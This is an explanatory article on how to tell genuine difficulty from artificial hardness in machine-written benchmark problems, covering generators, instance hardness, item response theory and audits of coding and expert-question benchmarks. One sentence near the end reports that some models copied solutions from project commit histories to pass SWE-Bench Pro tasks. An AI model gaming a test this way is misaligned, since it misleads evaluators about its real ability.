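# Genuine difficulty and artificial hardness in machine-written test problems

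## Machine-written test problems and what makes one hard

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. People used to write these problems by hand or take them from school and university exams, but programs and language models now write a good share of them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 31.2% used items generated by a language model.

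Machines can easily write test problems, and anyone can ask for harder ones, but it is difficult to tell what makes the results hard. If every system scores zero on a problem, the problem may require a difficult idea. It may also have the wrong answer recorded, leave out a fact needed to solve it, or require so much routine work that solvers make mistakes.

### The parts of a test problem

Here is a small example. A domino covers two adjacent squares. In how many ways can dominoes cover a board 2 squares high and 10 wide without gaps or overlaps?

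Let T(n) be the number of ways to tile a board of width n with dominoes. Either one upright domino fills the last column, leaving a board of width n − 1, or two flat dominoes, one above the other, fill the last two columns, leaving a board of width n − 2. So T(n) = T(n − 1) + T(n − 2). With T(1) = 1 and T(2) = 2, the first ten values are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, so the answer is T(10) = 89. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) gives the count for width n as F(n + 1), the Fibonacci numbers shifted by one place.

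To turn this into a test problem, a builder needs a statement (the question as the solver reads it), an answer key (89) and a checker (the rule or program that decides whether a submission counts as correct). A checker that compares raw text will accept "89" and reject "89 ways", even though both are right.

Programming problems have more parts. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a system that rewrites old coding problems into harder ones, represents each as a tuple (S, C, T, E): the statement, a reference solution, a hidden set of tests, and the harness that runs submitted code against them. A submission is correct if it passes every hidden test, not if it matches a single recorded answer, so the tests and harness together serve as both answer key and checker.

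### Three ways machines write problems

The simplest generator is a template with a blank. In the board problem, the blank is the width n, so a program picks n at random and computes the answer from the recurrence. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) defines a family of such problems as a generator that samples instances and a validator that returns 0 or 1 for a proposed answer. A rule-based solver computes the correct answer from the instance's hidden structure. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built over 100 generators of this sort in *REASONING GYM*. Some of their settings control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph, some control structure, and some change only the presentation, such as variable names. *Reasoning Core* (2026) gives each generator one "difficulty knob", a single number that raises proof depth, the number of variables or the length of a plan.

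Turning such knobs does lower scores, and Stojanovski and colleagues recorded steep drops between their easy and hard settings for every model family they tried. But the knob often controls the size of the problem. With n set to 1,000, the domino problem has a 209-digit answer but takes exactly the same reasoning as with a smaller n. *ArgGYM* (2026), a generator of problems about conflicting arguments, describes its fifteen settings as representing "increasing structural richness rather than calibrated difficulty".

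A language model can write problems more freely, from a prompt alone or by modifying a seed problem. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o the titles of 21 hard programming problems and asked for new hard problems that kept the algorithmic core and added large inputs and tight constraints. GPT-4o wrote 385. *BenchEvolver* reverses the usual order. The model first changes the reference solution so that the seed's method no longer suffices, then writes a statement and tests around the new solution. In *Code2Math*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) use three agents on mathematics problems. One modifies the seed with the help of Python, one looks for flaws in the proposed solution, and one scores the gain in difficulty from 1 to 5. A problem that has only become more tedious scores 2 and is rejected. Problems are accepted from a score of 3, which means the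 standard solution template no longer works.

The remaining method is a training loop, in which one model (the proposer) writes problems for another (the solver), and both learn from the results. In the version that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) formalises, the proposer writes a program and an input, a computer runs the program, and the output becomes the answer key. A program that counts tilings, with the input 10, would yield 89 with nobody checking a recurrence. The solver then makes several attempts. If s is the share that succeed, a common reward for the proposer, as *CompassPlay* (2026) sets it out, is

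r = 1 − s, for 0 < s < 1.

A problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one solved in seven out of eight earns 0.125. A problem the solver always gets right is too easy, and one it never gets right may be impossible, so neither earns this reward. These loops mainly produce training problems, which can also serve as tests. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that long runs using only this reward drift towards artificially complex problems.

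### Why builders want problems that models fail

Models now solve most of the older benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by a deliberately widened standard error to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means their first and fifth models were less than about 0.6 of these widened standard errors apart.

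On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, *BenchEvolver* reports that leading models score above 99% on the newest easy problems and above 90% on average. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the familiar benchmark made of text-only, easily graded problems that experts can do in several hours is obsolete. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) says that the usual response is to build harder benchmarks or keep updating existing ones, but that people struggle to write and verify problems as fast as models improve. This makes it appealing to have machines do the work.

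Benchmark builders are also advised to aim for low scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. It also cites a "-200%" rule from Ofir Press, a creator of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench. Under this rule, problems should be so hard that today's models would still score zero even after a threefold improvement. Such advice makes it easy to define a hard problem as one that no model solves. That definition is attractive because it gives a number, needs no expert, and can be applied by a program to thousands of candidate problems overnight.

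Calling a problem hard because models fail it is still a poor definition. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay drawn from work on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, calls it the naive definition: "Relativity is hard. A tricky puzzle is just tricky." Bercovich reports that many task authors start with a prompt that works and delete words until the model fails. The resulting problem meets the definition, but the underlying task is no harder than before.

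Selecting the problems a model fails also concentrates errors. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 problems, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and a good model solves 95% of the sound problems. It fails about 48 sound problems and, barring luck, all 50 with wrong keys. A builder who keeps only the failures raises the share of broken problems from 5% to about half.

Luck can also make problems look hard. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines a builder who tests one model and keeps only the 30% of problems it got wrong, so that model scores 0% on the new benchmark. If errors were independent across models, a second model of equal ability would score 70%, which would look like a leap even though there had been no progress. As shash42 acknowledges, errors are correlated, so the real jump would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

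### One board, five harder versions

The domino problem shows how differently failures can arise. Each of the following changes could push its pass rate down.

A problem can appear hard only because its answer key is wrong. Dickau's *Fibonacci Numbers* explains that F(n) counts the tilings of a board of width n − 1. If a generator ignores the shift and uses F(10) for a ten-column board, it records 55, which is the count for nine columns. Every solver who reasons correctly is then marked wrong, and only those who make the same mistake pass.

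A problem can be ambiguous because it doesn't say whether reflections count as different. If it asks how many "different patterns" dominoes can form on a 2-by-10 board, the answer 51 is correct only if a tiling and its left-right mirror image count as the same pattern. Thirteen of the 89 tilings are their own mirror images and the other 76 form 38 pairs, which gives 13 + 38 = 51, the tenth term of OEIS's *A001224*. (Flipping the board top to bottom changes nothing, because flat dominoes on a board of height 2 always come in stacked pairs.) Both 89 and 51 are reasonable answers, but if 51 is the recorded answer, the checker accepts only 51. A version on the programming site Eolymp avoids the ambiguity by stating that symmetric coverings count as different.

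The problem can be restated in unexplained jargon, as in "Find the number of dimer coverings of the ladder graph with ten rungs." MathWorld's *Domino Tiling* gives "dimer covering" as another name for a domino tiling, and the ladder graph is the 2 by 10 board with a point for each square. The answer is still 89. How much harder the jargon makes the problem depends on what the solver has read. A clever schoolchild who could have found the recurrence is stuck until someone supplies two definitions, whereas a language model that has read a lot of mathematics may not slow down.

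A problem might list twenty boards of different widths, ask for the sum of their counts, and require the total in base seven, with its digits reversed, inside a labelled data structure. Each board adds another chance of an arithmetic mistake, and the format adds a few more, but no part of the problem needs anything beyond the recurrence. Bercovich's example of the formatting problem is an agent that fails because it put a dollar sign in a field where the checker accepts only a bare number.

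*A new idea.* Ask for the number of domino tilings of an ordinary 8 by 8 chessboard. The statement is shorter than the original and contains no trap, but the old argument breaks down. On a board of height 2, one count per width is enough. On a board of height 8, dominoes can stick out across the line between two columns in many different patterns, and the solver has to see that each pattern needs a count of its own, carried forward column by column. The alternative is a remarkable formula, which MathWorld gives for any board of side 2n:

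2^(2n²) ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ ∏ⱼ₌₁ⁿ [cos²(iπ/(2n+1)) + cos²(jπ/(2n+1))].

For n = 4 it comes to 12,988,816. Correcting the key, clarifying the wording or explaining the vocabulary would not help here, because there is nothing to repair. (Cutting two opposite corners off the chessboard calls for a different idea again.)

### What the test claims to measure

Educational testers faced this problem long before language models existed. In testing, the construct is the ability a score is meant to reflect, and construct validity is the degree to which scores support claims about that ability. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test itself. One threat to validity he named is construct-irrelevant difficulty, which occurs when features of a task unrelated to the construct make it harder for some people. The standard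 example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers get low marks even when they know the subject.

Bean and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They split a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task, and they advise builders to measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". One of their concerns is that producing a structured response can be a challenge in itself. In their sample, 21.1% of benchmarks required one, and they recommend testing that skill separately and allowing retries.

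Two working definitions follow from this.

- **Genuine difficulty** is difficulty that remains when the problem is correct, clearly stated and supplied with every fact it assumes, and that belongs to the ability the test claims to measure.
- **Artificial hardness** is failure that disappears when someone repairs the problem, clarifies it, or relieves it of labour irrelevant to what the test claims to measure.

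Artificial hardness is a wider notion than Messick's, which concerned irrelevant obstacles, such as heavy prose, that lower only some people's scores. Artificial hardness also includes wrong answer keys, which defeat nearly everybody, and the best solvers most reliably. A problem can be both genuinely and artificially hard. For example, a chessboard question with a wrong key may contain a real idea, but its zero pass rate doesn't measure how hard that idea is.

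Messick's companion term, construct-irrelevant easiness, covers cases where a solver succeeds for reasons outside the construct, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. The answer to the chessboard question, 12,988,816, appears in reference works. A model that has memorised it can answer correctly without having the idea, so a deep problem may still fail as a test of depth.

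Both definitions depend on the phrase "claims to measure", and Messick warned that deciding what is irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematics might count as a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but the American teachers' standards that Messick cites made it part of a broader construct called mathematical power. How the domino versions are classified also depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a test is about the vocabulary of statistical physics, "dimer covering" is part of what it should ask about, and a gloss would spoil the question. A builder ought to supply the facts the test assumes, but not the ones it is testing.

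The twenty boards can also be legitimate. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses tasks that are deliberately easy but tedious for people, and the models of that time failed them once the task parameters were large enough. In a study of whether models stay accurate through long routine work, the tedium is part of what is being tested. Bercovich makes a similar allowance for tasks made up of many smaller ones, where managing the whole process may be the point. The wrong answer key can't be justified this way, because 55 is not the right answer for ten columns, whatever ability the problem is meant to test. Failing to specify how to treat reflections would be legitimate only if the definition of success changed, for instance to reward a solver who points out that the question has two readings.

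The same problem can be genuinely hard in one benchmark and artificially hard in another, and a builder who has not defined what the benchmark measures cannot tell which. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the articles they reviewed defined the phenomenon being measured, but in nearly half of those the definition was contested.

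## Measuring difficulty by how often solvers fail

One model's failure is weak evidence that a problem is hard. The average failure rate across many different solvers is a steadier measure, and machine-learning researchers have long used such averages to find the hard examples in their data.

### Instance hardness

The idea comes from classification, where a program (a learner) studies labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. In 2014, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier, in *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, defined the hardness of a single example as one minus the probability that a learner gives it the recorded label. For an example x with recorded label y and a trained learner h,

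IH(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x, h).

Any one learner has its own quirks, so they average over a set of m learners:

IH(x, y) = 1 − (1/m) [p(y | x, h₁) + … + p(y | x, hₘ)].

In the simplest version, each probability is 1 if the learner predicts the recorded label and 0 if it doesn't, so instance hardness is the share of learners that fail to predict it. A finer version uses each learner's confidence in that label. For test problems, the answer key replaces the label and solvers replace learners, so instance hardness is one minus the average pass rate.

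Smith and colleagues chose nine varied learning algorithms by grouping 20 common ones according to how often their predictions differed and taking one from each group. They ran the nine on over 190,000 examples from 64 data sets, always scoring an example with models that had not trained on it. Of these examples, 17.5% were missed by at least half of the algorithms and 2.3% were missed by all nine.

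These scores identify the hard examples but don't explain them. For that they tried eight further measures, of which the most successful was k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN). Take the k examples whose features are closest to those of x, and compute

kDN(x) = (neighbours whose label differs from that of x) / k.

If four of an example's five nearest neighbours have a different label, its kDN is 0.8. If all five share its label, its kDN is 0. Other measures use the number of splits a decision tree needs to reach the example, or how rare its label is.

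Across all the data, kDN had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the simple version of instance hardness and 0.875 with the confidence version. Label rarity correlated at 0.52 with the simple version, and the two forms of tree depth correlated at 0.32 and 0.48. Smith and colleagues concluded that the main source of hardness is class overlap, where examples of different classes have similar features.

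The result is partly expected, because three of the nine learners classify by looking at nearby examples. But the correlation is still 0.67 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Overlap doesn't explain every failure. The learners misclassified one example in the ar1 data set 91% of the time, although only 37% of its neighbours had a different label and none of the other measures strongly marked it as hard.

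### The same score from different causes

Suppose a table describes small animals by weight, diet and whether they fly, and labels each one bird or mammal. Somebody has entered a sparrow as a mammal by mistake. The table also contains one bat, correctly labelled as a mammal. Ten learners study the rest of the table, and nine of them call both animals birds. Each animal then has an instance hardness of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

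The nine learners are right about the sparrow and wrong about the bat, but both animals get the same score. kDN doesn't distinguish them either, since the nearest neighbours of both are birds and both get the maximum of 1. But the sparrow's label needs correcting, whereas the bat's record is fine and the table could use more bats.

The domino problems can produce the same tie. If ten models attempt the ten-column board with the mistaken key of 55, and nine answer 89 while one happens to make the same mistake as the key, the problem scores 0.9. The chessboard question, with its correct key, also scores 0.9 if only one of the ten models solves it.

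Smith and colleagues expected mislabelled examples and outliers to score high, and one of their uses for the score was to remove hard examples before training. This can help because losing a correctly labelled hard example may do less harm than learning from a mislabelled one. A benchmark builder who wants hard problems keeps the high-scoring examples instead, including the mislabelled ones.

A decade later, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, complained that "hardness" was still a vague term and that methods for detecting it were finding different things under one name. They separated three cases by what has changed relative to ordinary data:

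- A **mislabelled** example has ordinary features and the wrong label.
- An **out-of-distribution** example has the right label, but its features lie outside anything the data source would produce. It may be close to the normal data, like a pixelated image, or unrelated, like a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits.
- An **atypical** example is valid and correctly labelled, and the source does produce such examples, though rarely.

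The bat is atypical. Formally, the source produces atypical examples with a small positive probability and out-of-distribution examples with probability zero. But a builder with a finite data set often cannot tell which kind an odd example is.

Each type comes with a rule for producing it, so researchers can plant hard examples of a known type and check which ones a detection method finds. Seedat and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight subtypes in more than 14,000 set-ups and found that performance varied with the type of hardness. None of the 18 published methods they surveyed had come with a quantitative test on rare but valid examples, which a builder would least like to lose.

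These categories only partly fit test problems. A problem with a wrong answer key is a mislabelled example, and one that uses the term "dimer covering" is a little like an out-of-distribution example for a solver who has only read about tilings. The chessboard question doesn't fit naturally into any category, because its difficulty comes from the idea needed to solve it. That is different from being rare, since a routine method may solve a rare problem but fail on a famous one.

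### Which solvers fail

An average also throws away who failed. Two problems can each defeat half of the solvers, but one may defeat the weaker half while the other defeats people more or less at random. Educational testers keep this information with item response theory, a family of statistical models for tests. A common version gives the probability that a solver answers a problem correctly as

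P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the solver's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success on the problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half, and the curve has slope a/4.

Take two problems with b = 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.2.

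| Solver's ability θ | Pass rate, a = 2 | Pass rate, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 40% |
| −1 | 12% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 55% |
| 2 | 98% | 60% |

The average solver passes each problem half the time, and each problem has an instance hardness of exactly 0.5 over these five solvers. But only the first problem is much use for measuring ability. Suppose a solver's ability is either −1 or +1 and you don't know which. A correct answer to the first problem multiplies the odds that it is +1 by e², or about 7.4, while a correct answer to the second multiplies them by about 1.2.

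An ambiguous problem statement can cause low discrimination. If solvers at every skill level are equally likely to count mirror-image tilings separately or together, whether they answer 89 or 51 is close to a coin toss. Discrimination can also be negative, meaning that stronger solvers do worse. A wrong answer key can cause this, and benchmark auditors use such patterns to find problems worth checking.

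High discrimination doesn't prove that a problem is genuinely difficult. The sum over twenty domino boards may separate models very well, because better models tend to make fewer slips. The fitted θ measures whatever ability the problems in the test mostly share, so if most of them are long calculations, it will largely measure accuracy in long calculations.

To estimate θ, a and b, a statistician starts with a table of solvers against problems and looks for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. This requires a lot of answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* is a public table of results on the benchmark of that name, a set of expert-level questions. It covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the cells are filled, or about seven results per question. That is very little data for estimating both a question's difficulty and its discrimination.

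The method is least useful for the problems that builders of hard benchmarks value most. If every solver fails a problem, the fit keeps improving as b increases without limit, and a could have almost any value. Builders can learn about a from right and wrong answers only if some solvers succeed.

### Difficulty depends on the solver

Item response theory in this form gives each problem a single difficulty value, b, for all solvers. Instance hardness similarly depends on which learners are in the set. Smith and colleagues pointed out that if every conceivable way of classifying the data counted equally, every example would be equally hard. Differences in hardness appear only once somebody decides which learners matter. They chose algorithms that people had found useful, and accepted that a different set would give somewhat different scores.

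For AI benchmarks, the most important choice is whether the solvers are people or models. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, compared difficulty ratings from the two. For each of 60 language models, they trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a problem's difficulty from the numbers inside the model as it reads the problem. The ratings for problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) came from an item response model fitted to human attempts, and those for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, came from language models' success rates.

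The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human-derived ratings and 0.58 with the model-derived ones. On programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, which are also rated from human performance, the best correlation was 0.81.

Lugoloobi and Russell then trained one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and repeated the probing at each step. The probes for human-derived difficulty held steady or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got worse in the early and middle layers, by as much as half. After removing the general trend over training, they found that test accuracy tended to be higher when the human-difficulty probe was stronger and slightly lower when the model-difficulty probe was stronger. They concluded that difficulty estimates based on model performance become misaligned as models improve.

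A serious weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of rating cover different problems. GSM8K consists entirely of school arithmetic word problems, and if these differ little in difficulty, any rating of them will be hard to predict, whoever supplied it. Noise in the models' success rates would have the same effect, as Lugoloobi and Russell suggest. Settling the question would require rating one set of problems both ways. Even so, a rating built from the failures of last year's models seems to describe only those models, so a builder who reuses it should measure again.

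Google DeepMind looked for the widest disagreements between people and models. On November 24, 2026, it released a benchmark of 544 elementary questions, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanity's First Exam* as a test of the "reliability floor". One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants.

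The top five models scored between 96% and 98% with a single try at these problems. The main score is stricter, since a model gets credit for a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four on each version. On that measure the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the 18 models tested scored 18.6%. Each of the top five could solve every family at least once in four tries, so they lost credit more because they were inconsistent than because they couldn't solve the problems.

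Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did so in 92.4%, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in a few families. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that 316 of the questions include an image and that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, though that share may not hold for Astra in particular. The neon sign is therefore a fair problem in a test of reading pictures, but not in a test of logical reasoning.

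According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters solved each seed question, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on one attempt, which is below the best models' score on a single try. The comparison is loose because the human figure covers the seed questions and the models' figure covers all the variants. Still, on pass rates alone, these questions may be slightly harder for people than for Astra, so it would be wrong to treat the exam as a list of things that people can do and the best models can't.

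*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday questions, such as what happens to soup on a stove, and found that both were inconsistent in similar ways across related questions. When people answered the same questions twice, their accuracy on the two rounds correlated at 0.60, so a good part of the pattern was stable. Human and machine difficulty can be related even if they differ a great deal on a given problem.

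DeepMind accepted a seed question only if at least one of five models made at least one error in four tries. Suppose each model answers some question correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of at least one error in the 20 tries is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a question that all five models nearly always solve would usually pass this part of the filter. Kelly and colleagues also required a failure to look absurd for so capable a model. Choosing questions this way is reasonable for a test of reliability, but the scores can't be used to estimate how often models fail on everyday questions in general.

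## Problems that are hard because they are faulty

A fault in a problem can make every solver fail, including one who understands the problem perfectly. The fault may be in the answer key, the problem statement or the checker.

### Kinds of fault

A wrong answer key is the plainest case. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert-level questions mentioned earlier. One concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word fragment, and a target model accepts it with probability

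min(1, P(target) / P(draft)),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give that fragment. The question asked how often proposals succeed if the same model plays both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is always. The key said the rate was below 1, because graphics chips may carry out the two calculations slightly differently. That happens on real hardware, so it is easy to see how an expert came to write it, but it isn't a property of the algorithm.

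An ambiguous problem statement has several reasonable readings, but the answer key records only one. Bercovich's rough test is that if two experts each write a checker from the statement, anything that passes one checker should pass the other. The domino question that doesn't mention mirror images fails this test, since one expert would accept only 89 and the other only 51.

Some problems have no solution. For example, a board 3 squares high and 5 wide can't be tiled with dominoes, because it has 15 squares and each domino covers two. If a problem asks for such a tiling, a checker that looks for a valid one will reject every answer, including the correct reply that the task is impossible. The contradiction is usually harder to see. In a chemistry question about a complex of proteins and lipids, Zhai and colleagues found that wrong molecular masses left the equations with no solution. The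 corrected masses satisfy 3 × protein + 3 × lipid = 101,553 daltons, with a lipid mass of 1,501 daltons, which fits cardiolipin.

Other problems have a solution that only their author could find. Bercovich compares some synthetic tasks to a cipher that looks simple but is impossible to break unless you already know the answer its inventor built it around.

A problem's tests may also check for something the statement never mentions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs from real Python projects. The model sees the bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the algebra library SymPy, where a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic missed the root zero. The programmers who fixed this bug also fixed two other problems in the same change, and the hidden tests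 cover all three. Models often fixed the bug described in the report but failed the tests for the other two.

Finally, a checker may reject valid alternative solutions. In a task from the code-analysis tool Pylint, the original programmer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name doesn't appear in the bug report, and a fix can work without a function of that name, but the tests will then crash before they check anything. Bercovich says this usually happens because authors base the checker on their own solution instead of on the instructions.

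A checker can also accept incomplete work, which makes a problem look easier than it is. A builder who keeps only the problems that models fail will tend to discard problems with lenient checkers and keep those with overly strict ones.

### Why keeping the failures concentrates the faults

A formula generalises the earlier example of 1,000 generated problems. Let f be the share of candidate problems that are faulty, and s the share of sound candidates that models solve. Suppose that models never pass a faulty problem and that the builder keeps only unsolved ones. The builder then keeps all the faulty problems and a share 1 − s of the sound ones, so the faulty share of what remains is

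f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

If 5% of candidates have wrong keys and models solve 90% of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys among the candidates marked unsolved is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates as models improve.

| Sound problems solved | Sound problems kept | Faulty problems kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
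| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 50 | 98% |

The generator makes the same number of mistakes in every row. Before filtering, the odds that a problem is faulty are 1 to 19. Filtering multiplies those odds by 1/(1 − s), so they rise tenfold each time the models' failure rate on sound problems falls tenfold. A builder who reruns last year's procedure with this year's models will therefore get a worse benchmark, even if the generator has not changed.

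The 5% is only for illustration, and the formula assumes that every faulty problem survives the filter. Some may not, because a solver may repeat the mistake in the key, which is more likely when the same model wrote the problem, or pick the intended reading of an ambiguous statement by luck. If only a share g of the faulty problems survives, filtering multiplies the odds that a problem is faulty by g/(1 − s) instead. With g at 60% and s at 90%, the faulty share after filtering is 24% rather than 34%.

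Keeping only problems that models fail repeatedly can increase the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose models miss a sound problem 10% of the time through independent slips. Requiring two misses in a row then reduces the 95 surviving sound problems to 9.5 but keeps all 50 problems with wrong keys, so the faulty share rises to 84%. In practice, fewer sound problems are lost because a model that lacks the necessary idea will also lack it on the second attempt.

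Harder candidates help, as the first row of the table shows, but only if they are no more likely to be faulty. Suppose a builder asks for harder problems and models now solve only half of the sound ones, but the fault rate rises from 5% to 20%. A third of the problems kept are then faulty, almost the same share as before.

Reviewing problems after filtering lowers the share that are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of the faulty problems and discard no sound ones, 10 faulty problems remain alongside 95 sound ones, so about 10% of the benchmark is faulty. But if models solve 99% of the sound problems, so that filtering removes them, about half the benchmark is still faulty after the same review. A generator that checks its answers by brute force produces fewer wrong answer keys, but the check doesn't fix ambiguous problem statements.

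### The audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was already a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, software engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three people on each, and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI looked into whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

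OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour the description never mentioned, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

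Those 82 problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The fault rate among the problems that o3 struggled with was more than three times that minimum. The benchmark's actual fault rate is unknown because the audit didn't cover the other 362 problems.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this in training, since Django's code and release notes are public. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems, and each could reproduce details of some original fixes or problem statements.

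In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter checked each task's instructions, its tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to each project's code ran tests, read nearby files and looked at how earlier attempts had failed, which helped them tell a real omission from something a competent programmer could work out from the surrounding code. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision.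 OpenAI judged 200 tasks broken in this review, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates from the two reviews that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

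The faults fell into four main groups:

- tests that enforce implementation details the prompt doesn't specify
- prompts that omit requirements the hidden tests enforce and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete fixes pass
- prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a contradictory problem in which the task specifies one space but the hidden test requires two.

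The 30% should not be read as the share of tasks that are artificially hard, because tests that check too little make a task easier. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agent review. Subtracting these leaves about 25% and 23%, so the two reviews come much closer together on the other faults. (This is approximate, since a task can have more than one fault.)

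The figure is also uncertain in both directions. It would rise if there were faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed over, which neither review covered. But a model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 on the engineers' count. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and guesswork or memory may explain others. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

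OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the tasks' origin. Programmers wrote the bug reports and tests for each other, often in the middle of long discussions, and a test written to confirm one particular change is a poor standard for judging other fixes. A program that automatically collects these reports and tests also collects the mismatches.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Academics and other specialists wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), but the organisers chose among them by much the same rule as in the calculation above. A system tried each submission on several leading models before any person reviewed it. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human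 reviewers, who did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes.

Under these rules, a small error rate among the submissions could become a large one in the exam. About 19% of attempts got through the filter. If 15% of those were faulty, as few as about 3% of all attempts could have been faulty. This estimate ignores the human review, which presumably removed some of the faulty questions.

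In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

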